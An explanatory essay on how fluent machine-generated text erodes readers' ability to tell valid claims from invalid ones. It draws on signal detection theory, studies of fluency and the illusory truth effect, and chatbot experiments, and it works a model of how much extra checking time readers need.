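# Fluent machine-generated text and the effort of telling valid claims from invalid ones

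## What do readers judge by when they do not check every claim?

People who read a news article, a scientific paper or a chatbot's answer seldom check every claim. They judge most claims by what they already know and by surface cues, which are features visible on a quick reading, such as sound grammar, a confident tone, exact figures and references. Researchers have taken a new interest in these cues because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make false claims read as well as true ones. When that happens, a quick reading separates the two less well, and readers have to check more to stay as accurate as before.

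From here on, a valid claim means one that is true, or one that its stated evidence or argument supports. Surface plausibility means how likely a claim seems from its wording, tone, structure and format alone. A claim can have either without the other. For example, a misspelled complaint about a cracked bridge may be right.

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI-written summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults. The Decoder reported from Pew's data that when a summary appeared above the search results, people clicked on a link to one of its sources about 1% of the time. Some of those searches, such as one for a film's running time, will have needed no check, so the low rate overstates how often people neglect to check claims.

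### One paragraph at four depths

Take an invented paragraph from a health article:

> Short afternoon naps improve memory in older adults. In a randomised trial published in 2019, people over 65 who napped for half an hour a day remembered 18% more words from a list than those who stayed awake, although the benefit was smaller in those who already slept well at night.

A footnote gives the title and journal of a real paper, but the paper does not describe a trial. Researchers sent 212 people a questionnaire asking whether they napped, and gave them one memory test. Whether a reader finds this out depends on how far they go in checking, which is called the inspection depth. The time, skill or money needed to check to a given depth is called the inspection effort.

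Skimming takes seconds. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were accurate, and the average judgement took 20 to 29 seconds, depending on the kind of tweet. Someone who skims the nap paragraph sees clean sentences, a percentage, a footnote and the sort of caveat careful people add, all of which favour accepting it.

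Readers can check a text for consistency in a few minutes with a little knowledge. They look at whether the figures agree with each other and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as the writer describes it. This would catch an article that put the gain at 18% in one place and 81% in another. It would not catch the problem in the nap paragraph, because a randomised trial with the result described there would be decent support for the opening sentence. The error shows only when the paragraph is compared with a document that the reader hasn't opened.

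A reader can check the claim against its source in perhaps ten minutes, if the paper is free to read. The survey cannot show that naps improve memory, because nobody was assigned to nap and healthier people may nap more.

Such cases are common in print. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared some 32,000 quotations in medical texts (claims that an author attributes to a source) with the sources themselves. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong. About half of those were major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one writer stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.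 Baethge and Jergas remark that checking a quotation is often straightforward, but checking every quotation in a paper with eighty of them takes much longer.

Redoing the analysis is a more thorough check than opening the source. Suppose the article's writer had correctly reported the survey's finding that older people who nap remember more words, even after the researchers allow for age. Opening the source would then confirm the claim. Only someone who obtained the data and reran the calculation would discover that the researchers had entered a third of the ages wrongly, and that the difference almost disappears with the right ages. That takes days, statistical training and access to data that the researchers may not share.

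Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, divides the checking of a scientific paper into four tasks: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, identifying unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. A reader can do some of this by skimming, but the rest requires following the whole argument. Ma also points out that every reader has to repeat this work. If a writer mistakes a survey for a trial, for example, a thousand readers might each need ten minutes to correct the error.

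### What good prose used to be worth

It was reasonable for readers to rely on the quality of the writing. To write the nap paragraph unaided, a person had to know what a randomised trial is and which caveat a specialist would expect. Most people who knew that had also learned to read the studies they cite, and those willing to spend an afternoon on the prose were often willing to spend as long checking the facts. Carelessness tended to show in the writing. Ma calls the effort of producing a plausible paper a "rough filter" for unreliable work, but makes this argument about incentives in a position paper and does not measure how well the filter worked.

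Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the value of such a filter as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often valid claims look convincing than invalid ones do. If nine in ten valid paragraphs read well and three in ten invalid ones do, the ratio is 3, so good prose triples the odds that a paragraph is valid. If nine in ten invalid paragraphs come to read well too, the ratio falls to 1, and good prose is no longer evidence that a paragraph is valid.

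The quotation studies suggest that the ratio was modest even in edited journals. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, almost entirely before chatbots came into wide use, and Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over that period. Other surface cues were little better as guides to accuracy. Baethge and Jergas found no significant link between the number of references and the error rate. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas predict a rate between 5% and 46% for a new study.

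Language models weaken the link further because of how developers train them. In the first stage, the developer has the model predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and adjusts it to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model learns many facts this way, because facts help with prediction, but it also learns how sentences usually go. After "In a randomised trial, people over 65 who napped", the usual continuation is an improvement with a percentage attached, and nothing in the procedure requires anyone or anything to consult the trial.

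Next comes preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people rate highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings and then scores the first model's answers in bulk. A rater who doesn't open the footnote will rate the nap paragraph on how it reads.

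Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that neither stage of training aims directly at truth. Plausible text and well-liked answers are often true, but only as a by-product, unless the developer builds verification into the training, for instance by running the code a model writes. Their account leaves open how often models are wrong. A model that is right nearly all the time can still word its rare mistakes as fluently as its correct answers.

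### Two ways to be fooled

Two readers may accept the nap paragraph for different reasons. One may be bad at telling valid claims from invalid ones, while the other may be good at it but inclined to believe what she reads. Psychologists separate this ability from this inclination with signal detection theory, which they first used to study how people hear faint tones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes its use in lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts.

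The theory assumes that each claim strikes the reader as convincing to some degree, and that the reader accepts it if the degree exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Valid claims are more convincing on average, but both kinds vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Accepting a valid claim is a hit. Accepting an invalid one is a false positive (a "false alarm" in the older literature). Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. With H for the share of valid claims that a reader accepts and F for the share of invalid ones,

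$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of 0 is guessing. The number c places the criterion, and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. Three imaginary readers show how the measures behave:

| Reader | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted | d′ | c |
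|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Carla | 80% | 34% | 1.25 | −0.21 |

Ben accepts many more invalid claims than Anna, but he distinguishes valid from invalid claims just as well. His standard for believing a claim is lower, so he also accepts more of the valid ones. That can be sensible. If 95 claims in 100 are valid, Anna makes 20 mistakes per hundred, nearly all of them valid claims that she rejects, while Ben makes about 11. Carla accepts invalid claims as often as Ben does, but valid claims only as often as Anna. Changing her standard would not bring her to Anna's figures; she would have to know more or examine the claims more closely. Anna would get Carla's results if invalid claims started to read better while valid claims and her own standard stayed the same.

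A false positive rate alone therefore cannot show whether readers have become worse at judging claims or merely more trusting, and the remedies differ. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) argue that training people to discriminate better will probably do little for those whose trouble is a low threshold for believing claims. In their two studies, on political statements and on statements about COVID-19 vaccines, people who scored well on tests of reflective thinking discriminated better. Differences in threshold also explained much of the variation in who believed false statements, though no personality measure reliably predicted those differences. Many people applied a stricter threshold to claims that did not suit their side than to claims that did.

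*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) may have found something like Ben's pattern. South Africans were better than other readers at recognising true news about their country and worse at recognising fake news that the researchers had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers attributed this to greater trust.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no answers alone. Small differences in d′ between groups with very different criteria are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in sensitivity.

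### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

Many experiments on machine-generated text ask people whether a passage is "real" or "fake". Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that this confuses who wrote the text with whether its content is true, since a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. The nap paragraph, for example, is invalid whoever wrote it. They had readers rate authorship and truth on separate sliders, and found that the readers could not tell human from machine authorship. But about 98% of the passages were machine-written, so the comparison includes very few human ones.

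Spitale and colleagues asked respondents whether tweets were accurate and whether a person or a machine had written them. The 220 tweets came from Twitter users and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Respondents correctly classed 78% of the accurate tweets and 91% of the inaccurate ones. If those averages are treated as one reader's scores, they give a d′ of about 2.1, with a slight bias towards disbelief. On authorship, respondents labelled 63% of both the human and the machine tweets as human, which gives a d′ of zero. However, the topics made accuracy easier to judge, because they included the flat Earth, homeopathy for cancer, and vaccines and autism, on which most respondents will have had a view before reading the tweets.

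People can sometimes tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), participants who compared replies from the much later GPT-5 with human replies beat chance in two tasks, with a d′ of 0.77 in one and 0.27 in the other. These figures do not measure whether participants would have caught an error in the replies.

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, found signs that a person can be good at judging whether a text is accurate without being good at recognising that a machine wrote it. They had GPT-4 produce three dialogues about exercise and mental health, alike in style and length, and gave each of 99 students one of them. Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of 7 for credibility and the two pseudoscientific ones 3.7 and 3.4, so content still made a large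 difference to their ratings. Students who more readily admitted that their health beliefs might be wrong rated the pseudoscience lower than other students did and the accurate dialogue about the same, but they were no better at recognising machine-written text. About 62% of all the students recognised it, but because a machine had written every dialogue, always answering "AI" would have scored 100%, and the study could not measure how often students mistake human writing for AI.

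Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones as evidence that how convincing a text looks no longer indicates whether it is true. But the reviewers were judging authorship. Because the generated abstracts described no real study, authorship and validity coincided throughout the test. The 32% figure therefore cannot show how often the same reviewers would accept an unsound abstract by a human author, or reject a sound one that a chatbot had polished.

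## Does text that reads easily seem truer, and do readers check it less?

A chatbot can make an abstract easier to read without changing its claims. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy something feels to read and understand. Fluency could mislead readers in two ways. It may make claims seem truer, so that readers accept more of them even if they check as much as before. It may also make readers check less. Either effect can occur without the other, since a reader may find a smooth paragraph more believable and still open its footnote, or skip the footnote without finding the paragraph more believable.

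Psychologists have studied for decades how fluency affects belief, but mostly by varying features other than the quality of the prose. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists features that change fluency, including the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of handwriting or a typeface, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. These features suit experimenters, who can change any of them without changing the words.

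### Easy colours

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some true and some false. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in either blue or red, which were easy to read, or green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students called a statement true more often when its colour was easy to read. Since colour has no bearing on where a city is, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading made the statements seem truer.

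The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations (d, not the d′ of signal detection). If judgements follow a bell curve, an easily read statement would seem truer than a hard-to-read one about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if colour made no difference.

Even that may be too high. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read statements in high-contrast colours faster than those in low-contrast colours, but were no more likely to judge them true. The faster reading shows that the colours did change fluency. Switching suddenly from hard-to-read colours to an easy one had no effect either, although Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke had reported in 2008 that unexpected ease makes a statement seem truer. After pooling their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that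 the colour effect "may not be as robust as previously thought".

### Repeated statements

Repetition has a larger and better documented effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later the same people judged lists that mixed these statements with new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions, reports that they rated the old statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Most attribute it to fluency, meaning that people process a familiar statement more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth.

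Researchers can measure how much repetition makes a statement seem truer by comparing a person's first and second ratings of the same statement, or by comparing their ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies in *The truth about the truth* and found an effect size of 0.39 with the first method and about 0.5 with the second.

Both figures are probably somewhat inflated. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, collected 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found fewer small studies with null results than one would expect, presumably because many such studies never reach print. After correcting for this, they put the effect at 0.37. By the same reckoning as before, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60 times in 100.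 The effect also varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Studies in which | Effect of repetition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| people first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| people first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| the material was trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| the material was news headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
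| the statements were true | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| the statements were false | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |

The largest contrast in the table concerns what people did when they first saw a statement. When experimenters asked them to judge its truth right away, repetition had little effect on how true it seemed later. Ye and colleagues suggest that the question prompts people to use what they know, so they rely less on how easy the statement is to process. The protection may not last, since Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it had worn off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

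The weaker effect for headlines matters because headlines are closer to what people read outside the laboratory. Experimenters usually pick trivia that few people know enough to judge, so ease of reading can influence their answers more. Headlines more often give readers some basis for judging. Ye and colleagues also think that the look of a social media post may make people warier.

The gap between true and false statements in the table is small enough to be chance. If repetition raises belief in both about equally, it mostly lowers the reader's criterion for calling a statement true, as in Ben's case, and has less effect on her ability to tell true from false. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) partly supports this interpretation. The researchers used a diffusion model, which treats a judgement as a running tally of evidence that stops when it reaches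 a limit for "true" or "false". Repetition moved the tally's starting point towards "true", which is a bias. It also made evidence for "true" build up faster, but only when the researchers counted reading time as part of the decision.

The polish of machine-written text may do a different kind of harm. If careless writers gain more from it than careful ones, it helps invalid claims most, and readers end up like Carla rather than Ben.

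### Does knowing better help?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested whether knowing that a statement is false, such as "the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth", stops repetition from making it seem truer. They established what participants knew from norms for the general population and from a quiz after the experiment. Repetition raised the truth ratings even of statements that contradicted what participants knew.

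In a second experiment, Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how this could happen. People might search their memory first and rely on ease of reading only when they find nothing there, or they might judge by ease of reading before consulting their memory. The second account fitted the answers better, and the researchers called the result "knowledge neglect".

The paper's title goes further than these results, because a reader can rate a claim as truer without believing it, for example by moving from "certainly false" to "probably false". Ye and colleagues also note that repetition has not reliably made extremely implausible statements seem truer. Still, the finding suggests that experts may not be safe from polished errors even in their own field, because people do not always use what they know.

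### From colours and repetition to prose

Colour is a poor stand-in for good writing because it affects how easily a reader makes out the letters, while good writing affects how easily she follows the meaning. Nearly all text on a page or screen is already legible enough, and a coloured statement about a city in Chile hardly tests comprehension.

Repetition comes closer, because it makes the meaning familiar as well as the words. Ye and colleagues found that restating a claim in other words made it seem truer at least as effectively as repeating it exactly (0.63 against 0.36, although only 16 results went into the higher figure and the difference could be due to chance). So the effect cannot depend only on recognising the same words. But having met a claim before is also some reason to believe it, since it suggests that other people make it too. Readers have no such reason to believe a claim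 that a chatbot has just made up.

Ye and colleagues describe a rival to the fluency account, in which repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, and a statement seems true when those things fit together. A language model tends to produce the usual continuation of a sentence, so the nap paragraph links naps, memory and old age in a way that many readers will have met before, even if nobody has published that particular result. If the rival account is right, such a paragraph might gain some of the benefit of repetition at first reading. This is a conjecture that the repetition experiments do not test.

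Neither 0.13 nor 0.37 is a usable estimate of how much good prose raises belief. A polished article could have a larger effect than either, because it also contains exact figures, references and caveats. A footnote, unlike blue ink, is a reason to believe a claim, though a weak one if nobody checks it. The effect could also be smaller, because someone reading a whole article has more to go on than someone rating a single line of trivia.

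### Can readers learn to distrust ease?

Treating ease as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to do this because the statements they find easy to process do tend to be true. If so, they should stop when the connection changes. Unkelbach tested this with a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false. Afterwards, participants judged easy statements to be less true than hard ones. In a further experiment, he trained people with colour contrast, and the reversal carried over to repeated statements.

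Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the habit of taking ease as a sign of truth was harder to reverse when people learned from repeated statements than when they learned from colours. What people learned from colours also did not carry over to repetition. These results suggest that a reader misled by a well-written chatbot answer might become wary only of the particular kind of ease that misled her, whereas Unkelbach's finding that learning transfers suggests she might become wary of polished writing in general.

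In either case she has to discover that she was misled. A reader who never opens the footnote to the nap paragraph learns nothing from having believed it, and may even count it as another fluent paragraph that was correct.

### Does hard print make people think?

The best-known evidence on whether readers check easy-to-read text less comes from a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have an appealing wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, 90% of those who saw the problems in a normal typeface made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who saw them in barely legible print.

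The apparent lesson was that difficulty jolts people into careful thought. If so, smooth text might do the opposite and let them coast.

The result did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), by Meyer, Frederick (who devised the test) and colleagues, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering over 7,000 people. The average scores were 1.43 out of 3 in easy print and 1.42 in hard print, according to the Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The researchers found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, or in different settings or formats. They found that hard print slowed people slightly, but saw little sign that people used the extra time to reason.

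Hard-to-read print might have failed to help because some participants lacked the arithmetic to solve the problems, however carefully they thought. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) tested this in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*. They found no benefit from hard-to-read print at any level of numeracy, and none on problems that needed no mathematics.

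These failures remove the main experimental support for the idea that ease of reading stops people from thinking carefully. Whether good prose reduces checking is still an open question, because solving a puzzle is a different task from deciding whether to open a source. Changing the typeface is also a poor substitute for changing the prose, as changing the colour was in the studies of belief.

### What Claude's users question

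Records of chatbot conversations come closer to the kind of checking at issue. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week, each with several exchanges. ("Fluency" here means skill in using AI, not ease of reading.) The main text dates the week to January 2026, but a footnote gives 2025, presumably by mistake. Anthropic had one of its models note which of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, appeared in each conversation.

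In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave fuller instructions. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

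The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in questioning. Anthropic also found that users who refined their requests over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and that refining was 9.7 percentage points more common in conversations with artifacts. These results would suggest more questioning in those conversations, which makes the drop more surprising.

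Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work as finished when it looks finished, which fits the worry about polish. Factual precision also matters less for many artifacts, such as page designs. And users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, where the chat log would not record it. This last explanation seems especially likely for code, because running a program is the obvious way to find out whether it works.

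The data are correlational, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Anthropic compared conversations that produced an artifact with conversations that did not, and it did not measure how polished the output was. Artifacts include scripts that crash and exclude well-written answers in the chat. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* nevertheless states that polished output "makes users less likely to check for errors", and the article adds that checking falls as output looks more polished.

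### Wrong answers on request

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, report experiments that can provide more evidence about cause. They used a seven-question version of the reflection test that Alter and colleagues had used. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the appealing wrong one, with a short explanation.

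People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

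The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tends to occur to people first, so many of them would have given it anyway. People did not consult the chatbot on about 47% of the questions where it was set to be wrong. If they got 46% of those right, like the people who had no chatbot, then the overall figure of 31.5% means that they got about 19% right when they did consult it. By this rough calculation, the bad advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. People followed the advice in about 80 of every 100 consultations, so in most of those cases they would have been wrong without it.

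In another of their experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their d′, a signal-detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, against 0.3 for the others. Because the chatbot erred at random, learning about one mistake could not help people predict the next. The most likely explanation is that they worked through more of the problems themselves, which would mean that part of the earlier failure came from not trying. Even with the rewards and feedback, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

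In a separate study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. These participants followed wrong answers about as often as those without a limit (72% versus 75%), but when they rejected a wrong answer, they were more likely to replace it with another wrong one.

Shaw and Nave attribute the surrender partly to the chatbot's fluent and confident wording, which they think makes people less wary. They also suggest that clumsier output could prompt more careful thought. Their experiments test neither idea, because the right and wrong answers all came from the same model in much the same style. The failed replications with hard-to-read print are also a reason to doubt the second idea. No one in the experiments received the same answers from a person or a printed sheet, so the results cannot separate deference to a chatbot from deference to any adviser who seems knowledgeable.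 To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give some participants the same wrong answers in awkward prose.

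## How much more inspection does fluent text demand?

Experiments with typefaces and trivia do not measure how much longer people must spend checking a text once good prose stops being a guide to validity. A small model based on signal detection theory can show what that extra time depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate actual reading time.

Suppose that Dana edits a health newsletter and has to accept or reject a long series of claims, half of them valid.

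### From first impression to verdict

When Dana skims, she forms an impression of each claim. Her impressions of valid claims are better on average by s standard deviations, so s is the d′ she would achieve on surface cues alone. If s is 1 and she sets her criterion halfway between the two averages, she accepts 69% of valid claims and 31% of invalid ones by skimming.

Then she inspects the claim. Each minute brings some evidence, which points the right way on average but sometimes misleads her. The evidence accumulates in proportion to the time she spends, but her random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of the time. The ratio of the evidence to that standard deviation is d′, so d′ also grows with the square root of the time, and its square rises by a constant amount, k, every minute. After t minutes, inspection alone gives a d′ of √(kt). With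 k at 0.2, one minute gives 0.45, and five minutes give 1, as much as the surface gives.

Studies of hearing support the square-root rule. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues played people faint tones in white noise and let them listen several times before answering. When the noise was fresh each time, their ability to detect the tone rose with the square root of the number of observations. The model assumes that checking a claim works the same way, but it may not.

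Dana now has two imperfect guides and must decide how much weight to give each. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains that if the errors of two cues are independent, the best weights are proportional to the d′ of each. The arithmetic is simplest if Dana scores the inspection evidence on a scale where, after t minutes, the gap between valid and invalid claims is kt and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is also kt. On that scale the right weight for the surface impression is s. The weighted impression adds s² to the gap and s² to the variance, so

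$$d' = \frac{s^2 + kt}{\sqrt{s^2 + kt}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d'^2 = s^2 + kt.$$

Because the squares of the cues' d′ values add, a weak cue helps little when there is already a strong one. Jones calculates that a second cue half as good as the first raises d′ by at most 12%.

### Losing the surface cue

Suppose Dana wants a d′ of 2, which with a neutral criterion means accepting 84% of valid claims and 16% of invalid ones. The surface supplies 1 of the 4 units she needs, so she must get the other 3 from inspection. At 0.2 units a minute, that takes 15 minutes.

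Now suppose writers start using chatbots, and invalid claims come to read as well as valid ones. If Dana knows this and ignores the surface, she must get all 4 units from inspection, which takes 20 minutes. The extra five minutes, s²/k, are the time she needs to replace the information she used to get from the surface.

She may well not know it. If she weighs the surface as before, she adds an irrelevant number to her evidence each time. Write s* for the distance by which the surface now separates the two kinds of claim, while s remains the weight she gives it. Then

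$$d' = \frac{s\,s^{*} + kt}{\sqrt{s^2 + kt}}.$$

With s* at 0, she needs about 24 minutes to reach a d′ of 2. If she stopped after her usual 15, she would reach only 1.5, less than the 1.73 that inspection alone would have given her. Jones similarly points out that in perception, people who weigh two cues badly can do worse than if they had relied on the better one.

Even with the 24 minutes, she does not return to her old error rates. Invalid claims now seem more convincing at first, so she leans towards accepting claims and accepts 89% of valid ones and 21% of invalid ones. She would need about 32 minutes to bring her false positive rate back down to 16% without changing her criterion.

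Polished writing could also become a sign of an invalid claim, for instance if careless writers used chatbots while careful ones kept writing their own clumsier prose. With s* at −0.5, invalid claims read somewhat better than valid ones, and Dana needs about 28 minutes if she keeps her old weights. If she knows about the reversal, she can count polish against a claim and needs just under 19 minutes, which is over a minute less than she would need with no surface cue.

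Jones cites experiments in which people and macaque monkeys gave a cue less weight on trials where it was less reliable. Readers may not make the same adjustment for polished text. They can see when a picture is blurred, but nothing in a polished paragraph shows that polish has stopped being informative.

Two of the model's assumptions may overstate the loss. One is that some claims still read better than others for reasons unrelated to validity. If chatbots made every claim read equally well, giving weight to how a claim reads would raise Dana's assessment of every claim by the same amount and add no random error. She would then need 20 minutes rather than 24, though she would still accept claims too readily.

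The other assumption is that errors in Dana's first impression are unrelated to errors in her inspection. But a reader charmed by a paragraph may also judge its evidence too kindly, so the inspection adds less new information. If the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.3, Dana would need about 19 minutes even if fluency were still a useful clue to validity, and only one minute more if it weren't.

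The extra time also depends on how accurate she wants to be, at least as a proportion of the total:

| d′ wanted | Surface works | Surface carries nothing and Dana ignores it | Surface carries nothing and Dana weighs it as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | about 24 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 45 minutes | about 50 minutes |

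Replacing the surface takes five minutes in every row. That adds an eighth to the work of someone who planned to spend 40 minutes. Someone who planned to spend two minutes would need seven, more than three times as long, and will probably accept more errors instead.

### Two minutes per claim

Two minutes is already generous for most reading. It gives Dana a d′ of 1.18 while the surface works. The table shows what happens if she keeps to two minutes after invalid claims gain the surface of valid ones:

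| | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
| After, if Dana changes nothing | 72% | 60% | 1.2 |
| After, if she only raises her criterion | 40% | 28% | 1.4 |
| After, if she ignores the surface | 62% | 38% | 1.7 |

Her false positives more than double, although she reads exactly as before. Since half the claims she sees are valid, the chance that a claim she accepts is valid falls from 72% to 55%. If 95% of the claims she sees were valid, that chance would fall only from 98% to 96%.

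A lower criterion in an experiment on machine-written text does not by itself show that readers have relaxed their standards. A psychologist who tested Dana before and after would find that her d′ had dropped to 0.34 and her criterion, c, had moved from 0 to −0.42. She would seem less discerning and more trusting, but only the claims have changed.

Being more suspicious of every claim is a poor remedy. Dana can bring her false positive rate back to 28% by requiring claims to be more convincing, but she then rejects 60% of the valid ones. She does better if she ignores how well the text is written and judges by the little she has learned in two minutes, though she is still much less accurate than she used to be.

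Landy reports in *Signal Detection Theory* that when experimenters make one answer more common or more profitable, people usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the theory's optimum. A reader who hears that false claims have become more common might therefore not become suspicious enough. However, those experiments varied how often signals appeared and how answers were rewarded, but they did not make the signals harder to distinguish.

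### Stopping when sure

Dana has so far spent the same time on every claim. A sensible reader drops an obviously bad claim early and spends longer on a doubtful one. *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) cites a result from statistical theory that people who may stop when they are sure need only about half as many observations for the same accuracy. In the experiments with tones, Swets and colleagues measured a 30% reduction. All of Dana's times could therefore be shorter on average.

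But a misleading surface can also do harm when the reader stops early. Suppose she accepts a claim once she is 84% sure of it. Before the change, a skim left her about 38% sure of a typical invalid claim. Now it leaves her about 62% sure, so she needs only about half as much favourable evidence to accept the claim. She will often stop sooner on the very claims that need a longer look. This resembles the finding that repeating a statement shifts the starting point of people's judgements towards "true".

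### Why polish adds no evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the likelihood ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the share of invalid things that look convincing. The numerator, the share of valid things that look convincing, is often close to 1 and can't rise much. Dana's case shows the same dependence, although her numerator is only 72%. It stays there while the denominator grows from 28% to 60%, so the ratio falls from about 2.6 to 1.2.

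The argument began with *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa et al., 2024), which examined programs that try to recreate what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity. These programs use image generators that can produce a lifelike picture even when the brain signal contributes little more than a rough category. Because realistic pictures are no longer hard to make, their realism is no longer a sign of accuracy.

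Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with hypothetical numbers. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do too, the ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If someone instead uses the reconstruction to pick the original picture out of 100 candidates, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1% of the time by luck, for a ratio of 90. The second test gives much stronger evidence about the same pictures because spurious ones usually fail it.

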